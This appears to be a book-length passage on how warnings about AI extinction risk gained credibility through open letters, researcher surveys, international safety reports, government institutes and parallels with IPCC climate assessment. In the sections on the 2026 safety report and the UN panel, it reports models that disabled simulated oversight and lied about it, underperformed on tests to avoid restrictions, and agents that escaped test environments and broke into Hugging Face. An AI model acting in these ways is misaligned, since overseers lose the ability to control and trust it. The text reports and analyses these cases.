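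Hinton had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, but large language models changed his mind. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it by combining the changes to their internal numbers, whereas people have to pass on what they know slowly, in words. He therefore thought digital models might already learn in a better way than the brain does.

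Bengio made a longer argument that month in an essay on how "rogue" AIs might arise. If the brain is a kind of machine, he reasoned, people can in principle build a computer with similar abilities and more speed and memory. Someone might then deliberately give it a destructive goal, or give it a harmless goal that it pursued by destructive means. The second possibility is close to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued twenty years earlier. Bengio later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety.

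These two warnings score much higher on the formula than the 2015 letter. Both men understood the technology and were questioning the value of their own life's work, and Hinton had given up a job to do so. But they were friends and long-standing colleagues who changed their minds within months of each other, so an official should not treat their warnings as wholly independent.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and hundreds of professors signed it. So did the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

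Unlike the 2015 letter, which had proposed research without mentioning extinction, the new statement mentioned extinction in its first line and proposed nothing. The signatories did not have to agree on how likely extinction was, when or how it might happen, or what anybody should do. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that a list of remedies would have diluted the message. Leaving out remedies also allowed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to sign and continue building more powerful systems.

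The statement quickly influenced officials. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed new steps towards governing AI worldwide and said the alarm bells over AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it". He was relying on the developers' authority, much as FLI and the Center for AI Safety had hoped officials would. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the shared view of experts, who were deeply divided.

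### A proposed ban and an appeal from employees

In October 2025 FLI published another short statement, this one calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed. FLI had also recruited people with no expertise in AI, including Prince Harry, the Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the Obama adviser Susan Rice and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

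Their names were evidence that a politician could support a ban without joining one side's cause, but they could not help anyone judge whether superintelligence is dangerous. The statement gave no test for "broad scientific consensus", which is a problem because Hinton and LeCun disagree so much. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, made a softer request. It warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Amodei signed. The signatories wanted these tools for use only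 if a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so even someone who thought it never would could sign.

The worry was I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, described in newer terms. Eleven years earlier, Russell and his colleagues had left that idea out of their letter and put it in the accompanying document.

### What surveys of AI researchers add

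An open letter doesn't show how many people refused to sign it, so a survey can give a better idea of what a whole profession thinks, provided enough of the people invited take part. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people were alarmed about superintelligent AI while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. Three later surveys asked about the risk in very different ways.

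| Survey | Invited | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | Median 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment |
| University College London (UCL), 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI |
| Field, published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

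*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. Staff at AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that focuses on existential risk, conducted the survey with others. On one version of a question about human extinction, which 1,321 people answered, the median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

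Dietterich declined an invitation to take part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the figures are too high. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her invitations mentioned only the future of AI progress, that her team paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn about AI.

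That is a good answer to the charge of self-selection, but it weakens the survey as a forecast, because people who have hardly considered a question are unlikely to answer it accurately. The answers also depended on the wording. One group gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, while another gave 5% for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. The first possibility is included in the second, so it cannot be more likely. Grace concedes that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, but she values them because they disprove the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

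Self-selection can be far worse than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a similar question with an audience at Harvard that had chosen to spend an evening on AI and extinction, and the average answer before the event began was 50.5%.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the largest survey of AI researchers so far, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided asking for probabilities, which they think hide the uncertainty in the field. Instead they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

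The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends on how the team sorted 3,718 written answers. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since some answers fell into more than one category. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the person who did most of the sorting acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. Still, however the answers are reasonably sorted, most researchers were mainly worried about something else.

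This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because the UCL survey measured researchers' priorities and the AI Impacts survey measured their beliefs. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

Each team also criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their UCL survey, while Grace puts it at 4%, against 15% for her own. Both UCL figures are right, because about 7.6% of those invited started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. Grace's 15% also counts everyone who answered anything, so the fair comparison is with the 7.6%. The great majority of people invited to each survey did not reply.

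The UCL survey dates from the summer of 2024, and opinion may have changed since. Four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in November in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. The surveys' questions were too different for the results to establish a trend.

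### Whether Russell's name persuades

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came close to testing directly whether a respected scientist can change minds. He randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts and asked for their opinions before and after they read it. The texts were Russell's "moonshine" essay, a piece by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing, but no text changed opinions by a statistically significant amount.

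After the reading, 87 people were still taking part, about 22 for each text, which was too few to detect a modest effect. The texts differed in their arguments as well as their authors, so the experiment cannot show how much Russell's reputation contributed.

Field found that 77% of the experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. This is a rather weak form of concern, much like the agreement Russell and Tegmark obtained in 2015.

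Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence reasonably well, and those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. However, the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, and most of those came through an AI safety fellowship programme.

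### The case against relying on eminence

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but according to Field he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. He argues that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and does not follow from intelligence, so machines would have it only if engineers put it there. He also thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world that real intelligence needs. In 2024 he wrote that somebody should have at least a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before anyone worried urgently about controlling machines much smarter than people.

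Russell answers the first point with the idea behind instrumental convergence, that a machine cannot achieve its goal once somebody has switched it off. LeCun's remark about cats is less convincing now that AI has improved sharply and agents have broken out of a test environment, though he could still be right about what language models lack. Because the three prizewinners disagree, people have to settle these points by argument and experiment rather than by reputation.

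Fisher and Severini argue more generally that knowing how current systems work gives a scientist only limited insight into machines that do not yet exist. They add that much of the dispute concerns how technology changes over long periods, which computer scientists do not study. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said that he is "mildly depressed".

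Other critics object to the company signatories. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records Meredith Whittaker's remark that some of the people calling for action in 2023 had the power to pause AI themselves. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accused some AI executives of wanting regulations that would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen also has a financial stake in AI and would gain from weaker rules.

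In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, CSER co-founder Price (2023) defends the warnings against *Nature*, whose editors had called them "fearmongering narratives" that benefit technology companies. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to justify action. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. If the precaution were as bad as losing 1,000 lives and the disaster would kill 8 billion people, the threshold would be one in 8 million. Dismissing the risk therefore requires far more certainty than investigating it.

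Taken literally, this reasoning would let anyone stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. But Grace describes those same estimates as unreliable, and a precaution such as a pause may fail or cause harm. His argument is convincing as a case for research but much less so for any particular policy. He illustrates it with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. He acknowledges that those engineers had designed the part in question, whereas nobody has yet designed the machine that Hinton fears.

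The charge of self-interest is fair against some signatories but not others. Company executives signed the extinction statement, but so did Bengio and Russell, as well as Hinton, who had just left Google. The motives of company employees are harder to judge. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers doubted explosive growth more than company researchers did. Company staff may know more because they see new systems first. People who believe in explosive growth may also be more likely to join these companies, or working there may encourage the belief.

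By September 2026 some insiders were speaking more bluntly than any of the letters had. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both companies, said anyone doing something so dangerous should "just slow down", and that the companies exaggerate how much they need to wait for one another.

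It is easier to believe that AI insiders are sincere when they criticise their own employers, though sincere people can be wrong. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security specialists argued that the incidents already on record were reason enough for tighter oversight, regardless of whose forecast was right.

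## Government institutes and international scientific assessments of AI risk

The security specialists who wanted tighter oversight needed governments to impose it. By then, British politicians had been hearing from researchers at FHI and CSER for more than ten years. This is weak evidence that policymakers accepted the researchers' views, because politicians hear from many experts and can ignore all of them. Ministers continued to regulate how people used AI rather than the technology itself.

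### From parliamentary evidence to Bletchley Park

That policy looked less adequate after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings in spring 2023. That spring, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who knew the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design a government Frontier AI Taskforce. According to TIME, he and his colleagues modelled it on Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, and no other government had anything like it.

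Some of the people involved came from the older existential risk community. The taskforce's first progress report, which the UK government published in September 2023, lists Bengio and Paul Christiano as members of its advisory board, alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Christiano, who had helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, became head of AI safety at the new American institute in 2024. Byline Times (2023) complained that the taskforce included followers of effective altruism and that private interests might sway it. The community's ideas could reach ministers through these members, but their presence does not show how much influence those ideas had. Clifford, who led the negotiations for the summit that followed, came from start-up investment.

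Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and of control problems "relating to alignment with human intent". Stuart Russell had suggested the word "alignment" to MIRI only nine years earlier. But the signatories did not mention extinction, and they also covered human rights, fairness and privacy.

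Critics of the summit disagreed about what was wrong with it. One of the academics in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* objected that the organisers had defined safety narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and so ignored a decade of research on the harm AI already does. An expert quoted in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) complained that the signatories had stretched "safety" to cover so much that the Declaration might be "largely symbolic". Both have a point, because the agenda was narrow and the final text was broad. The older existential-risk community also cared about present harms. In CSER's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, a researcher welcomed the passages on bias and privacy, which matter to vulnerable people today.

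The Declaration was not binding. Eleven governments and eight companies also agreed to work together on testing new models before release, but that was voluntary too. The lasting results were the AI Safety Institute, which Britain formed from its taskforce, and a "State of the Science" report under Bengio, which the governments agreed to support. According to the Institute for Government, the governments modelled the report's advisory panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate assessment body.

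### How Bengio's team writes the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has a mandate to give governments a shared, up-to-date scientific understanding of what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. In February 2024, in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, ministers "re-branded" it as the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. It had its present name by the first full edition in January 2025.

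Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the scope, chooses the writers and makes the final decisions on the content, including the wording. About 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts but cannot veto them. For the 2025 edition, Canada chose its chief science adviser and the United States chose an official from its Department of Commerce.

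A secretariat at the British institute runs the process. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent international home. The arrangement resembles what David Guston called a boundary organisation, since scientists write the text and officials can use it.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. The government nominees then reviewed a combined version, as did a group of senior scientists, campaigning organisations and companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which make the systems the report assesses, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

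The rules require the writers to be impartial and to disclose their interests. The writers may use work that has not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast for journals, but they must cite "only high-quality sources". The rules do not define high quality, which leaves a lot to the writers' judgement in a field where researchers put so much of their work in preprints and on web forums.

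The writers must state clearly when experts agree and explain why when they disagree. If the government nominees cannot agree, Bengio decides, and a dissenter can put a different view in a footnote or an appendix. The writers may not recommend any policy. Instead, they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. On loss of control, for example, they ask whether governments should limit what AI systems may do in critical infrastructure, describe a drawback of each option, and leave the choice to the reader.

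The older AI risk community contributed to the 2026 edition but did not control the result. Anders Sandberg, Allan Dafoe and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, all formerly of FHI, commented informally on drafts. Russell and Hinton were senior advisers, but so was Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 and thought the AI Impacts survey alarmist.

Futurism received less credit as a source of the ideas. Both full editions trace the fear of losing control to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. That history is accurate, but it omits the transhumanists and singularitarians who kept the idea alive around 2000. Whether or not anyone intended it, the omission is boundary-work, and it gives a disputed idea a respectable origin.

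### Loss of control in the 2025 and 2026 editions

Bengio's team had little research to rely on for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). They called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and pointed to the 2023 extinction statement, but warned that expert opinion "cannot replace research". More research was available for the full editions. The table compares the second edition with the first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025).

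| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
| Conditions | AI has the necessary abilities and uses them to undermine control | The same, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity |
| Systems of the time | Unable to undermine human control | Early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at the level required |
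| Main new evidence | Modest advances in tests of OpenAI's o1 | Models that disabled simulated oversight, recognised tests and exploited loopholes |
| Worst outcome some experts take seriously | Human extinction | Human extinction |

The 2025 edition still relied on theory. It described mathematical models that support an idea much like Bostrom's instrumental convergence, and quoted Russell's example of a machine whose only purpose is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". The 2026 edition's account of loss of control replaces the mathematical argument with experiments.

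In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled the simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models did worse on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Bengio and colleagues were cautious about what to infer, because researchers had set up these situations in laboratories and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The British institute tested the steps a model would need to take to copy itself to new computers, and found that two models were good at obtaining computing power but less consistent at the other steps. Models at the time could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to open a cloud computing account.

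The vocabulary became more cautious too. The 2025 list of ten dangerous abilities included "scheming", with a note that the word did not imply a humanlike mind. The shorter 2026 list replaces it with "oversight evasion". Summerfield and colleagues had criticized such words between the two lists, but the writers do not explain the change.

The evidence had grown in a year, but the overall judgement had hardly changed. Both editions reported that expert opinion "varies greatly" and described a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous". That position is reasonable, because the experiments showed that models could do some of the necessary things but gave little indication of how often a far more capable model would do them unprompted. Bengio himself put more weight on the new evidence, saying in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been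 "only theoretical until this year".

An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that took a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. It cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every seven months. At that rate, task length grows about 3.3-fold between one edition and the next. The UN's scientists later put the doubling time at four to seven months, and at four months the growth is eightfold.

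The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, had a nominee on the panel in 2025 but is not among the 29 countries listed for 2026. According to Bengio, American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. They gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether they disliked the content or were avoiding international agreements in general. The report lost American support in the same year that its evidence became stronger.

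### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly founded a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). Two Americans serve on the panel anyway, because members represent themselves, not their governments. Members serve three-year terms, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

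Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel advises but does not prescribe, and UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. Its subject is much wider than the report's, including farming, children's rights and the gap between rich and poor countries. In its preliminary report that July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) still warned of possible "catastrophic outcomes" and wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would follow instructions. Bengio and Ressa presented the report to governments in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* records that the American delegate talked about adoption and economic growth, while the EU delegate asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline.

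On 21 September the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The February edition of his other report had set out the same three conditions but described AI as incapable, at the time, of causing a loss of control.

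The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the panel defined loss of control more broadly, as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Agents that escape control for a short time may meet that definition, but they do not meet the February one, since people stopped them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Its graver concern was that current training can give agents goals of their own, but it also found that the people running the test had neglected basic cybersecurity.

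The two reports' agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be, because they share a chair and several other people. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were also senior advisers for the 2026 edition. Hoda Heidari, another panel member, helped write the 2025 edition. The panel's wider membership still adds some weight, because scientists from about 40 countries had a chance to object.

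### What the institutes test

Assessments like these summarise other people's research, while government institutes can examine the models themselves. According to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, Britain set up its institute to test advanced systems, do basic safety research and share information with other countries and organisations. The tests now cover cyberattacks and assistance with chemical and biological weapons. They also cover several concerns close to the older community's fears, such as whether a model could copy itself or cheats.

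The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, works more closely with industry. NIST (2025) calls it companies' "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. It concentrates on cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and also looks for foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries. Its check for cheating in cybersecurity exercises was partly a check on its own tests, because finding an answer online does not show that a model can break into a system.

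### Dropping the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the interior ministry. eWeek quotes the government as saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although at its launch the government had wanted it to explore every kind of risk, including social harms. Kyle still argued, in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that Britain could not get the economic growth it wanted from AI without reducing the risks.

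The American government followed on 3 June, in blunter terms. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he promises to concentrate on "demonstrable risks".

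This second round of distancing differed from the first. The Singularity Institute gave up "singularity" partly because scientists laughed at the word, but neither Kyle nor Lutnick mentioned science fiction, futurism or extinction. Kyle distanced his institute from arguments about bias and free speech, and Lutnick distanced his from regulation. By then "safety" had become a broad term used by many groups, and it had gained political opponents. This time ministers chose the new names, rather than researchers.

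The effect was mixed for researchers worried about catastrophe. Both institutes kept biological weapons and large cyberattacks, which could kill a great many people, on their agendas. Loss of control over AI fits less well under "demonstrable risks", because nobody could demonstrate it outside a laboratory before 2026, but the British institute continued to study it after changing its name.

Other critics thought the names signalled real policy changes. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute worried about the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, because AI models bring their own security weaknesses to military systems. The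 American name may change again. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", which would add "security" to the name but still leave out "safety".

### Official words and binding rules in late 2026

By the end of 2026, officials were using language that many AI scientists had found embarrassing ten years earlier. On 23 September Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Two months later António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

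In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human limits and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

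None of these statements is legally binding. Guterres cannot make law, and an essay in a party journal can show what officials are allowed to worry about long before any ministry writes a rule. Politicians can also say such things easily because they do not have to enforce them. A better test of policy acceptance is whether a government has given itself the power to stop a company.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer described three main proposals before the US Congress: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. None had become law by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act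 would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that in August the White House announced its own framework for evaluating advanced models but chose not to publish it, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is.

The EU does have binding rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The law covers "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must assess loss of control as one of these risks, a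 fear that began on transhumanist mailing lists.

The extent of the Commission's powers is still unclear. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments. The agents escaped during research, before the companies had put the models on sale, and some lawyers argue that the law exempts research.

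## How climate science built authority through consensus assessment

Governments modelled the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But climate scientists began from a much stronger position than AI risk researchers. They had a physical theory and decades of measurements before they asked governments to act, and few people took them for futurists. Their main problem was that companies that stood to lose from emissions cuts paid people to argue that the science was unsettled.

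Around 1860 the physicist John Tyndall showed in his laboratory that carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat radiation. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. Charles Keeling began regular measurements on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, when the air held about 315 parts per million, and the figure has since passed 420. A simplified version of the theory gives the eventual warming from carbon dioxide:

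warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Climate sensitivity is the warming caused by each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration in the atmosphere. If it is 3°C, a rise from the pre-industrial 280 parts per million to 420 produces about 1.8°C of warming once the oceans have finished warming in response. Scientists disagreed about the sensitivity, but they could test their estimates against temperature records.

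The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway blamed campaigns financed by the fossil fuel industry for much of the delay in dealing with climate change. In Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty*, a critic calls their book *Merchants of Doubt* a "polemic" and objects that it treats a reasonable view of uncertainty as a form of denial. The critic argues that people don't need to know exactly how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be to think the risk worth reducing. That is logically right, but a politician who wants to delay can still use uncertainty as an excuse. The IPCC made this harder by recording what scientists agreed on and having governments approve the wording.

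### How the IPCC writes a report

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Its three groups of scientists cover the physical science, the impacts of warming, and ways to limit it. According to the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, 194 governments and more than a thousand volunteer scientists take part in the IPCC.

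Governments first agree on the scope of an IPCC report and elect the scientists who will lead the work. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and those scientists choose among the nominees (IPCC, 2024). Other experts comment on a first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments comment on a second draft, and governments comment again on the summary for policymakers. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who do not write the text but check that the authors consider every comment and that the chapter reflects genuine controversies. *IPCC Process* adds that the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and authors' replies along with the final report.

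Government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the authors. They work by consensus, so one country can hold up a sentence for hours, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters. Governments only "accept" the full report, which runs to thousands of pages. According to the IPCC (2021), this means they regard the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced, but have not discussed each line.

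Authors must also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. "Likelihood" is a probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Authors normally give a likelihood only when the evidence is strong enough to support one. A scientist can therefore have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or low confidence in any forecast.

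### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's best-known finding is that people are warming the planet. Its authors strengthened the wording in every report for three decades.

| Report | Finding on the human contribution | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural | None |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" human influence | None |
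| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | At least 66% |
| 2007 | They very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of that warming | At least 95% |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the air, oceans and land | Stated as fact |

The claim changed between reports, so the table does not track the probability of a single statement. A "discernible" influence could be a small one, but by 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was that people had caused practically all the warming. Confidence still clearly rose, and scientists had good reasons for this. They had a longer record and better models, and they had found that the upper atmosphere was cooling while the lower atmosphere warmed, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both.

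The IPCC gained credibility from its early caution. In 1990 it expected to need another decade or more to detect the human effect on the climate with certainty, so sceptics could not easily accuse it of having decided the answer in advance.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Caution can also make a forecast wrong. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues rejected the common charge that climate scientists exaggerate. They argued that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and calm, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

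In its 2001 report, the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted, but the IPCC had no model of these changes that it trusted. It therefore assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the same rate, and explained the omission in a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

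Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on the ozone layer. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, thought IPCC scientists' own best guesses were often more pessimistic than the figures they published. Another interviewee said later authors had grown more careful after seeing industry attack Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC's 1995 chapter on human influence on the climate.

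Brysse and colleagues argue that outside pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because geologists showed the same reluctance over a question with no political stakes. Many resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic.

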